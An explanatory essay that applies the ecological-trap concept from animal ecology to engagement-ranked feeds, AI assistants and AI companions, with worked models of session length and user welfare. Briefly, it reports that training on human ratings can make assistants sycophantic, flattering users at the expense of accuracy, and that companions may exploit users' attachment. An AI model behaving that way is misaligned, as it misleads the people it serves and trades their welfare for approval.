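# Ecological traps as a model of engagement-optimised AI systems

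## What is an ecological trap?

An ecological trap is a habitat where animals survive or reproduce less well than in another available habitat, but which they prefer or like just as much. Ecologists developed the idea to explain why birds, insects and other animals sometimes settle in places that harm them, usually after people have changed the landscape. The idea may also apply to recommendation feeds, chatbots and AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or a partner). These services compete for repeated use, and critics say that many users keep coming back to ones that leave them worse off. Whether such services are traps in the ecologists' sense depends on the details of the theory, which mayflies illustrate most clearly.

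### Mayflies on a dry road

Each May and June, mayflies emerge from a mountain creek near Budapest, mate in the air around sunset and look for water to lay their eggs on. Many females lay their eggs on an asphalt road a few metres from the creek. One egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die on asphalt.

In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) traced the error to the way mayflies find water. Light reflected off a smooth, level surface becomes polarised, which means that its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, in this case horizontally. Mayflies detect this polarisation, which human eyes hardly notice, and they mistake it for water when it is strong.

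To show this, the three researchers laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in half a minute. At the height of swarming on one evening in May 1996, they counted 166 on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminium foil. Polarisation could account for the difference. Reflected light was 55% polarised from the black plastic and 31% from dry asphalt, but less than 10% from the white plastic, the foil and matt black cloth. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected no longer vibrated horizontally, the mayflies ignored it. Brightness could not account for the difference, because the matt cloth was about as dark as the black plastic but drew hardly any insects in later trials, and neither could temperature, because the sheets were equally warm.

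Asphalt matches this cue for water better than a creek does. Ripples on a creek scatter the direction in which reflected light vibrates, and light coming back up from below the surface weakens the polarisation further, whereas asphalt is dark, opaque and still. The open sky above the road also attracts mayflies, which need it for mating, and the road's warmth prolongs their evening swarming by about 15 minutes. Kriska and colleagues conclude that asphalt can act as a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural thing it resembles.

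They inferred this from their polarisation measurements and did not give mayflies a controlled choice between road and creek. The evidence for dragonflies is more direct. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, cite experiments in which dragonflies flew to crude oil rather than water, stuck to it and died.

The term "supernormal stimulus" comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who found that animals often prefer a crude exaggeration to the real thing. *Supernormal Stimuli* (Mishra, 2025) retells two of his experiments. Gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on the parent's beak to get food, preferred a larger and more vivid red dot on a stick. Male sticklebacks, which attack red-bellied rivals, charged more fiercely at crude models with bright red undersides than at real males. The animals seem to follow a rule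 like "the redder, the better", which needs no upper limit as long as they never encounter anything beyond the normal range in nature.

### Why animals rely on cues

An animal has to choose a habitat before it knows how well it will do there. A songbird picks a nest site in spring, weeks before the insects it will need and the predators that may find the nest appear. So it chooses by *cues*, perceptible features such as the density of trees or the greenness of leaves. Robertson and Hutto describe cues as usually linked only indirectly to what makes the choice a good one. Natural selection keeps a cue in use as long as the animals that follow it do well on average in terms of *fitness*, their success in surviving and reproducing.

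Following a cue works while the conditions that shaped it persist. Road construction can change those conditions in a week, but natural selection takes generations to respond. Robertson and Hutto give the example of newly hatched sea turtles, which find the sea at night by the light of the open horizon. Where buildings line the beach, their lamps lead the hatchlings inland, and few are likely to survive. The hatchlings' preference for light has not changed, but following it no longer leads them to the sea.

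A female mayfly that lays her eggs on a road can hardly learn from the mistake. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* reports that adults live for 24 to 48 hours and that females die as they release their eggs.

Human disturbance usually causes ecological traps, but the definition doesn't require it. Water insects also died in the natural tar pits of Rancho la Brea in Los Angeles during the Pleistocene, probably because the tar reflected light as asphalt does. Traps can also last a long time. Robertson and Hutto point out that a trap that covers little ground compared with the good habitat around it puts only weak selection pressure on the population as a whole, so the faulty preference can persist.

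### Severe traps, equal-preference traps and how they form

A habitat is a *severe trap* if an animal is more likely to choose it than another available habitat where its fitness would be higher. If the animal is equally likely to choose either, the poorer habitat is an *equal-preference trap*. Robertson and Hutto, who drew this distinction, expect severe traps to do more damage because they pull animals out of good habitat, while equal-preference traps catch only those that happen to settle in them.

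X can become a trap if its attractiveness rises, its quality falls, or both. Robertson and Hutto illustrate these possibilities with hypothetical examples.

Suppose first that a bird judges habitat by the density of shrubs. Habitat X has few shrubs and is poor; habitat Y has many and is good. A restoration programme plants shrubs in X until it looks like Y, but doesn't improve the things that shrubs used to indicate. The bird can no longer tell the two apart and settles in either, which makes X an equal-preference trap. If the planting continues until X has more shrubs than any natural habitat, the bird will choose X over Y, and the trap is severe. The mayflies' road is also a severe trap, because it was built beside an undamaged creek and presents a stronger form of the cue than the creek does.

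A trap can form when a habitat's quality falls but its appearance stays the same. For example, an insect-eating bird may settle wherever the vegetation looks fresh and green, because green leaves early in the season normally mean plenty of insects later. If foresters spray part of a wood against insects, the leaves still look the same but the food is gone, and the birds settle in the sprayed and unsprayed parts alike. Robertson and Hutto put a real case in this category, Lloyd and Martin's study of the chestnut-collared longspur, a grassland bird. Males arrived at about the same time in native vegetation and in fields of an introduced plant, which suggests that they liked both equally. Pairs in the introduced vegetation lost more nests to predators, and their chicks grew more slowly.

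The spraying example produces only the milder kind of trap, because the birds are choosing between two parts of what had been a single habitat and prefer them equally. If the foresters had instead sprayed the wood that the birds rightly liked best, and made it worse than their second choice, the birds would still have preferred it and the trap would have been severe. Lowering a habitat's quality without changing its cues can therefore produce either kind of trap.

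Both changes can also happen together. In the last of the invented cases, the spray makes the leaves glisten, so the wood with the least food looks the greenest and draws birds away from the healthy one. Weldon and Haddad found something close to this in a field experiment on forest clearings cut with unusually long, convoluted edges. Such edges attract indigo buntings, a songbird of forest margins. Older males held these clearings and were more likely to return to them each year, but the buntings raised fewer young there, presumably because nest predators are also drawn to edges.

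Traps made by degrading existing habitat may be more likely to drive a population extinct than traps made by adding something new, according to a model by Fletcher and colleagues (2012).

### Sinks and undervalued habitats

Ecologists call a habitat a *sink* when deaths there exceed births, so that its population lasts only as long as newcomers arrive from elsewhere. A sink can be full of animals without being a trap, because the newcomers may have had no better option. In one study that Robertson and Hutto reviewed, older geese kept young ones out of the native habitat and left them to feed on farmland, where the food was poor. This doesn't show that the young geese preferred farmland, and they might well move if the older birds left. In a severe trap, by contrast, animals keep settling even when better habitat nearby is empty.

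Battin (2004), in *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, warns that confusing traps with sinks causes practical problems. Population models usually assume sources and sinks and leave out habitat choice, which can hide a trap's effect and make a population look safer than it is.

A place can be both a trap and a sink, as the road is for mayflies, since nothing hatches there. But birds in a trap might raise enough young to replace themselves and still do worse than they would have in nearby habitat. Robertson and Hutto therefore insist that a trap is a matter of how individuals behave, whatever happens to the population. The distinction between traps and sinks applies fairly easily to people. Someone who uses an app because their school or employer requires it is more like the young geese than the mayflies, however bad the app is.

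Cues can also fail in the opposite direction, leading an animal to avoid good habitat. If someone thins the shrubs in a good habitat but leaves everything else a bird needs, the bird passes it by. Ecologists sometimes call such habitats undervalued resources. The loss is harder to notice than the loss from a trap, because it consists of young that were never raised. The error may also be harder to correct, because an animal that never tries the habitat cannot discover its mistake. A person who avoids a helpful chatbot because an earlier one was useless would be making an error of this kind.

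### From ducks among gulls to evolutionary traps

The idea goes back to a three-year study of ducks nesting on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta (Dwernychuk and Boag, 1972). The ducks nested among gulls, which kept other egg-eating birds away. Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that more than 90% of the eggs would have hatched if researchers had not been trapping and handling the ducks. But the ducklings died, mostly in their first week, and in greater numbers where there were more gulls. Duckling survival fell to zero as a colony approached 500 pairs of gulls. A duck that judged the islands by the safety of its eggs would have rated them highly, even though its ducklings were likely to die there.

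Robertson and Hutto credit this paper with the first description of an ecological trap. But they found that it did not measure whether the ducks preferred the gull islands to other places, so this first case does not meet the standard that later ecologists set. The other early classic, a 1978 study by Gates and Gysel, does not meet it either. They found that birds nested most densely near human-made forest edges, where predators destroyed the most nests. Density shows where animals are, but as with the geese, they may be there for reasons other than preference.

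For about thirty years the concept came up only occasionally. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, then treated it as one kind of *evolutionary trap*, in which a cue that used to be reliable now misleads an animal. This can happen in any decision the animal makes, including what to eat, which mate to choose, where to live and when to migrate. Seabirds and turtles that swallow floating plastic are in an evolutionary trap that doesn't involve habitat. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* explains that the plastic has the colour, shape and motion of their prey.

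Usage has since changed slightly. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve "evolutionary trap" for the most severe mismatches, in which animals may prefer the behaviour with the worst outcome. In *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) wrote that biologists still poorly understood the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps.

The wider term, "evolutionary trap", fits media use more literally, because a person who opens an app is not settling in a habitat. "Ecological trap" is still the more useful term, because an ecological trap involves a choice between two available options, one of which is better.

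### Comparisons with media and AI

Most writers who have applied these ideas to people have used the supernormal stimulus but not the ecological trap. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett did this in a 2010 book, with examples ranging from candy and junk food to pornography and video games. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes her on the main difference between people and the animals in Tinbergen's laboratory, which is that people can make supernormal stimuli themselves: "We humans can produce our own." Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given an economic reason why they would in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). He argued that if people are free to buy video games, the market will supply the most engaging ones that anyone can sell.

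However, a supernormal stimulus is not necessarily a trap. It explains why one option attracts more than another, but not whether the more attractive option is worse. *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?* also likens the pleasures of stories (adventures, love plots, imaginary worlds) to superstimuli, and few people would call the novel a trap for that reason. Someone who calls a feed supernormal still has to show that it leaves the user worse off than something else they could have been doing.

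Related work uses the idea of *evolutionary mismatch*, in which evolved tastes misfire under conditions they did not evolve for. The standard example is a liking for sugar and fat, which served people well when both were scarce. *The Moderating Role of Social Network Size on Social Media Use* extends the idea to platforms that let a person have far more contacts than any ancestor could. *Morality in the anthropocene* treats extreme moral content online as a supernormal stimulus that triggers outrage. It also cites Bor and Petersen, who doubt the mismatch account.

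Two biologists, Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, come closer to the ecology in a Scientific American essay, *Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers* (2024). They argue that people evolved to enjoy learning because information was scarce and useful, and that they foraged for it in groups of a few hundred at most. Now people forage on platforms that make their money from advertising and use records of past behaviour to hold their attention. The essay describes an evolved preference, a sudden change of environment and a bad result. It never uses the concept of a trap, and it doesn't compare two options by which one people prefer and how well they fare with each. Bergstrom and Ogbunu also see a way out that mayflies lack, because people can step back and ask whether what they are doing is good for them.

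Another essay in the same magazine, *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, describes how prestige has become a less reliable cue. Copying prestigious people used to be an efficient way to learn, because prestige usually followed success. On a platform that amplifies whatever gets a reaction, people can fake prestige, so it becomes a poor signal of success. Ecologists would call this a decoupled cue, though the essay does not use their terms.

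Claims about AI companions are stronger, but the evidence for them is weaker. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks wrote a book, *Artificial Intimacy* (2021), about technologies that learn and exploit human social needs. *Fasten your seatbelt*, an essay from the University of Copenhagen, uses Tinbergen's experiments to explain how someone can feel attached to an AI. Mishra (2025) makes the strongest claim in *Engineered for Attachment*, calling AI companions "the most sophisticated supernormal stimuli we have ever encountered". An earlier post, *Irresistible by Design*, gives the reason that a companion offers endless patience and perfect attentiveness, and adjusts to each user during the conversation. A plaster egg can do none of this. But the claim is supported only by an ethics paper and press reports about one company, Character.AI, including the suicide of a teenage user. Mishra grants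 that users differ and that some will benefit. There is no comparison with how the same people would have fared without a companion.

The word "trap" does appear in work on recommender systems, but with other meanings. The anthropologist Nick Seaver compares recommenders to the traps that hunters build. COSMOS, a research group at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, scores "content traps" by how easily users enter a cluster of content and how strongly it holds them. Because the score measures only attraction and retention, a cluster of excellent lectures could score as high as a cluster of conspiracy videos.

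Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct application in *Evolution of the polycrisis*. They adapt the evolutionary trap to humans, consider well-being alongside fitness, and list 14 traps for global society, identified through questionnaires, seminars and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Three of the 14 are relevant here: automation that drifts away from human needs (with AI and robotics as the indicator), the spread of misinformation, and the loss of local social ties (with polarisation on social media as the indicator). They think societies may not yet be trapped by the loss of social ties. Their evidence is largely expert judgement, and they study industrial society as a whole rather than individual decisions, such as whether to spend an evening on a feed or with friends.

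Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues also observe that researchers have used the trap concept almost exclusively for non-human species and use the term "mismatch" for people. Exceptions include *The evolution of personality disorders*, which applies the term "ecological trap" to the craving for fat and carbohydrates. Nobody seems to have applied the full theory to recommender systems or AI assistants, which would mean establishing which of two available options users prefer, measuring which one leaves them better off, and checking whether the two rankings conflict.

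## How can optimising for engagement separate what users choose from what serves them?

Ecological traps usually form by accident, as when asphalt laid for other reasons attracts mayflies. The companies behind feeds and assistants, by contrast, intend to attract people. They measure how users respond and adjust the product to get more of that response. This makes the product better if users respond most to what does them good. Otherwise, it can make the product more attractive while its value to them stays the same or falls.

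### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to X (2026), each time someone opens the feed, software gathers candidate posts, partly from accounts the person follows and partly by searching the rest of X for posts that match their past activity. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number of candidates at about 1,700 in the 2025 version. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted.

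A machine-learning model then takes the person's record of likes, replies and shares and predicts how likely they are to do each of 15 things in response to each remaining post. Eleven of these usually signal interest, such as liking, replying, clicking or lingering. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

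score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them gets a lower score. The system then makes a few adjustments, such as keeping one author from filling the feed, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list some of the weights X published in 2023 for ranking posts: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a user will like a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply. On these three actions, the photo scores about 0.18. A provocative political post with a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 3% chance of a reply scores about 0.44, so it ranks above the photo even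 though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the political post would still rank higher, with a score of 0.18 to the photo's 0.14 or so.

This sum doesn't depend on whether the user was glad to have seen the post, and an angry reply adds as much as a friendly one. Li and Gao point out that adding reactions together also lets likes and retweets make up for a lack of replies. Among tweets from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sources, against 46% for high-credibility ones. When Li and Gao simulated 2,083 other ways of setting the weights, about three-quarters of them widened the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility tweets. They treat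 replies as a sign of thought, but people also reply to insult each other, and a source's credibility is only loosely related to whether a reader is better off. Even so, the result suggests that badly chosen weights are not the whole problem.

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement and that this holds people's attention. They drew on public documents and a workshop with participants from seven platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

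Platforms rarely optimise for engagement alone. Meta asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts how others would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, although one reported that its predictions correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with users' actual answers. Platforms also score posts for quality, and they have commercial reasons to do so. When Facebook dropped some quality measures, including a penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was growing after three months. Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, which is too short to detect either reversal.

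### How ratings train an assistant

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual next steps. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and use them to train a separate *preference model*, which predicts what people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

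In the standard version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick one. The preference model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to fit a large number of real comparisons. The preference model can then score answers that no person has rated, which lets developers train the assistant on far more examples than raters could read.

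Training an assistant on people's ratings resembles ranking posts by engagement, in that a model predicts people's reactions and the product shifts towards whatever gets the best ones. A rating is more of a judgement, though, because someone who picks an answer has at least considered whether it is good, which someone who lingers on a post may not have done. But raters judge an answer when they read it, before anyone has acted on it. If the question was whether to leave a job, they can tell which answer is clearer, warmer or more confident, but not what would happen to a person who followed the advice. Sharma and colleagues warn that most preference data capture short-term preferences and that human feedback can encourage *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They also found that users of Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual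 to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

Developers train today's assistants partly for approval and partly on synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, some of which may conflict with what raters like. Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central role.

### The assumption that both methods share

Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the inference that what people choose shows what they want or what is good for them. Feeds rely heavily on this inference. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists a prediction of "how likely you are to enjoy this post", which Meta infers from behaviour such as whether the user likes, comments on or reshares a post and how long they spend on it. X likewise uses a person's engagement history to judge what is relevant to them. Training on ratings relies on a milder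 form of the same assumption, that the answer people approve of when they read it is the one that serves them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of crisps at a party to show why what people consume is weak evidence of what they want. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host cannot tell the two cases apart from how much the guest ate. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, which is a reason to expect the same problem online.

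Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) concludes that engagement alone can't establish that recommendations are good for users, and that platforms need evidence of what people say they want. Personalised ranking isn't necessarily harmful, though. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually estimate that worth from people's choices, so the finding partly depends on the assumption that choices reveal preferences. The same paper cites a formal analysis by Anwar and Hardt, who show that a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts people and what serves their long-term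 interests.

### From habitats to feeds

There is no published matching of the parts to follow, but one is easy enough to construct.

| Ecological trap | Feed | Assistant or companion |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | An evening on the feed | Taking a problem to the assistant |
| Another available habitat | Whatever else the person could do, including using a plainer feed | A friend, a professional or a less agreeable assistant |
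| Cue | How appealing the feed feels | How pleasing and convincing the answers feel |
| Fitness | Welfare | Welfare |
| Change that may break the link | Ranking by predicted engagement | Training on ratings |

People can't observe in advance how an evening on a feed will affect them, so they use its appeal as a cue. That cue is often a fair guide. Optimising for engagement directly increases appeal, like the shrub planting in Robertson and Hutto's invented example, but it helps users only if their welfare also rises.

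The comparison is looser in one respect, because a bird settles once a season, whereas a person decides whether to open an app and then, after every post, whether to continue. These two decisions can differ, and Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that treats them separately.

### A model of a divided user

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. They count only the reflective self's gains as the user's welfare, a judgement someone could dispute. They also assume that the platform aims to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

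Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p* is the probability that, after any given item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *moreishness*.
- *q* is the probability that, after any given item, the reflective self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self for as long as it wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

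A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to continue. The user always consumes one item, then a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The impulsive self makes no difference during this phase because it also wants to continue.

At some point the reflective self has had enough. It would now like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The user therefore consumes one unwanted item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*). These items bring nothing, and each costs *W*. Putting the phases together gives:

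expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here is the gain over not opening the app. If the second expression is negative, the reflective self does not open the app and both quantities are zero.

Let *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and suppose the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without changing anything else.

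| *p* | Average session (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees sessions grow by half, takes this as a sign of happier users and keeps increasing moreishness. When sessions are longest, the user gains nothing from visiting, and a slight further increase in moreishness makes them quit the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the value of *p* that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They suggest that this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

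The model assumes that content doesn't change over time and that past use doesn't affect how much the user enjoys or craves the next session, whereas in a model of addiction it would. The result also doesn't depend on the platform being greedy, which makes it more troubling, because a change of business model would not be enough to fix it.

### Why session data cannot settle the matter

Suppose an experiment lengthens the average session from 10 items to 14. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 would do that and cut the user's utility from 5 to 1. Leaving *p* at 0 and raising *q* from 0.9 to about 0.93, by offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, would also do that but raise utility from 5 to 7. The platform would see the same increase in session length in both cases.

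Collecting more data on session length wouldn't help, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, a feed with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5 has the same distribution as one with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, with an average of six items per session. But if *W* = 1 and *v* = 4, a visit to the first feed is worth 14 to the user and a visit to the second is worth 2.

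Engagement can also mislead when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content isn't the most useful, then either it is more moreish or it takes longer to satisfy the user and gives less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. With *W* = 1 and *p* = 0, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowering *v* from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the average session to 20 items and reduces utility from 5 to 4. An assistant that spread a simple answer over several exchanges would have the same effect.

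What hooks the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self too, so platforms should not simply make their content as unmoreish as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting *v* rise with *p*. If *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p* in the first example, then raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from 10 items to 11 and increases utility from 5 to 6. Over this range, increasing engagement benefits the user. Beyond it, the extra enjoyment no longer makes up for the extra unwanted items. At *p* = 0.8, sessions last 14 items and utility has fallen to 4.2, and at about *p* = 0.9 utility reaches zero. A platform that stopped checking its users' satisfaction after finding that it initially rose with engagement would miss the later decline.

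So the platform needs information from outside the session, which it can get from surveys and design changes. If users report in surveys that longer sessions were better up to a certain length and worse after it, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A suggested break should make little difference to someone who wants to be there, but it gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If many users go as soon as a break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

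The platform can also count how many people visit. If *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 as before, but people differ in what else they could be doing, so that *W* is spread evenly between 1 and 1.5, then all of them visit at *p* = 0. Only 73% visit at *p* = 0.5, and only 14% at *p* = 0.8, because visiting is no longer worthwhile for people with better things to do. Those who still visit stay longer, but total use falls sharply.

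By this test, engagement ranking looks rather good. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that it increases retention, meaning how regularly people come back, as well as time spent. One of them, Jonathan Stray, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. On Kleinberg and colleagues' assumptions he must be right, because the users in their model don't come back to something that makes them worse off. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) replies to this kind of argument that people may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A user who returns for lack of alternatives is in the position of the young geese on farmland, which isn't a trap.

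### Overuse without a trap

Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model consume more than they want to, and a platform that optimises for session length can eliminate everything they gain. But they are not in an ecological trap, because the reflective self anticipates how much time the impulsive self will waste and opens the app only if the visit is worth it on average. A single visit may go badly, but over many visits users end up no worse off than if they had done something else.

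At *p* = 0.8, for example, the user gets a utility of 1 from a feed that could have given them 5. The better feed isn't available, but a user who foresaw the consequences of both would choose it if it were. The mayflies, by contrast, had a better option available in the creek.

Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still takes the next post with probability *p*, giving up *W* and gaining nothing. Each such post does look like a small trap, but the user allowed for them when opening the app, as a person might go to a party knowing that they will eat too many crisps. If the visit as a whole is still worth it, calling it a trap would be misleading. The same holds for a later model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), where a fully rational self decides whether to engage and an impulsive one decides for how long.

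### Adding a mistaken belief

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, even if they don't know *p*, *q* and *v*. Dropping the assumption of accurate estimates goes beyond their paper, but that single change is enough to turn the overused feed into a trap.

With *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 as before, suppose the true value of *p* is 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.5. They expect to look at 11 items and gain 4, so they open the app. The average session actually lasts 19 items and the user's utility is −4, whereas staying away would have given them 0. They prefer the worse option because it seems better than it is, which makes the feed a severe trap.

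With these numbers a visit breaks even at *p* = 5/6, so the feed is a trap only if the user believes *p* is below that point when it is actually above it. A user who believes *p* is 0.5 when it is 0.8 expects to gain 4 and gains only 1, but is still better off than if they had stayed away. Users can also make the opposite error. Someone who thinks *p* is 0.9 when it is 0.5 avoids a service that would have been worth 4 to them, much as an animal avoids a good habitat that it undervalues.

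For assistants, a mistake about *v* seems more plausible than one about *p*. Suppose nothing about the conversation is moreish, so *p* = 0, but the answers are so agreeable that the user values each at 1.5 when it is really worth 0.8. They expect a conversation to be worth 5, but it leaves them 2 worse off than spending the time on something else. The cue has failed because the pleasantness of an answer no longer indicates how useful it is. Training on ratings could produce this error if raters misjudge answers in the same way as users.

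The weak point of the extension is that people can learn. Unlike a mayfly, someone who opens an app every day has many chances to notice that the visits aren't worth it, so something must sustain the mistaken belief. The user may have judged the feed correctly when *p* was 0.5 and failed to notice that *p* has risen since, like the birds in the sprayed wood. Or the harm may appear later and elsewhere, for instance as tiredness at work, so the user doesn't connect it with the feed.

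If the belief persists, it also removes the limit on how much harm the platform can do by mistake. Well-informed users quit once *p* passes 5/6, which protects them and gives the platform a sign that something is wrong. Users who still believe that *p* is 0.5 keep coming. If the true value rises to 0.95, their average session lengthens to 29 items and their utility falls to −14, but the number of visitors doesn't change.

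## What takes the place of fitness, and what would show that users are trapped?

Kleinberg and colleagues could stipulate how much a visit was worth to their imaginary user. With real users, anyone who calls a feed or a chatbot a trap has to measure what people prefer and, separately, how well they fare. Ecologists need the same two measurements for birds and insects, and most studies of suspected traps have not obtained both.

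### Three criteria that few studies meet

Robertson and Hutto ask for three kinds of evidence before they accept that a habitat is a trap:

1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally.
2. A reasonable measure of fitness, such as the number of young raised, differs between the two.
3. The animals do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one they like just as much as the better one.

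Any study that meets the third criterion also meets the second. Separating them is still useful because many researchers find that animals do worse in one place than another without finding out which the animals prefer.

Robertson and Hutto applied the criteria to 45 papers whose authors claimed to have found a trap, or which others had cited as evidence of one. The researchers had estimated survival, breeding success or both in 34 of them, but had measured preference in a reasonable way in only eight. Five papers met all three criteria. Many of the researchers had not set out to test for a trap, so a study that failed the criteria isn't necessarily a bad one.

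Four of the five are the studies of mayflies, dragonflies, buntings and longspurs described earlier. The fifth is Remeš's (2003) study of blackcaps, a European songbird. Blackcaps arriving in spring settled in a plantation of black locust, an introduced tree, before they settled in natural floodplain forest, although they lost more nests to predators in the plantation. Robertson and Hutto call the evidence on blackcaps and longspurs weak because each study had only one plot of each habitat. They may have judged the mayfly evidence too generously, since the mayflies were not given a controlled choice between road and creek.

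Later reviews found more traps. According to Horstmann (2021), in *Ecological traps in bees and butterflies*, Hale and Swearer (2016), in *Ecological traps*, examined 127 publications and accepted 29 as demonstrations. That is 23%, compared with Robertson and Hutto's 11%. Robertson and Blumstein, in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, counted 43 qualifying papers covering 100 species. Their figure isn't comparable with the other two because they included evolutionary traps of every kind, required only evidence of preference and a measure of its effect on fitness, and left out species whose conservation status the International Union for Conservation of Nature had not assessed. They also started from 594 papers found through searches and citations, most of which may never have claimed to show a trap.

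Horstmann then looked at ten studies of bees and butterflies and found only one that demonstrated an existing trap. Conservationists in Oregon had planted a butterfly's host plant in restored wetlands that flood for part of the year. The butterflies fly when the ground is dry, so they probably can't tell which plants will end up under water. They laid more eggs on the wetland plants, which stood out more because introduced grasses had overgrown the plants on drier ground. Eggs in the wetland were about one-seventh as likely to survive. Horstmann suspects that traps are hard to prove rather than rare.

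A plausible account of a misleading cue can also be wrong. Thick-billed longspurs, declining birds of the North American prairie, look for sparse vegetation in April, and stubble fields have plenty of bare ground. Tractors work those fields later in the season. Swicegood, Ellison and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes*, therefore expected crop fields in Montana to be traps. They used sound recorders to learn where males settled first and followed 222 nests. Males settled in fields and native prairie at about the same pace. About 24% of nests survived, and successful nests produced 2.9 young on average, with little difference between the two habitats. The fields seem to be an acceptable alternative to native prairie.

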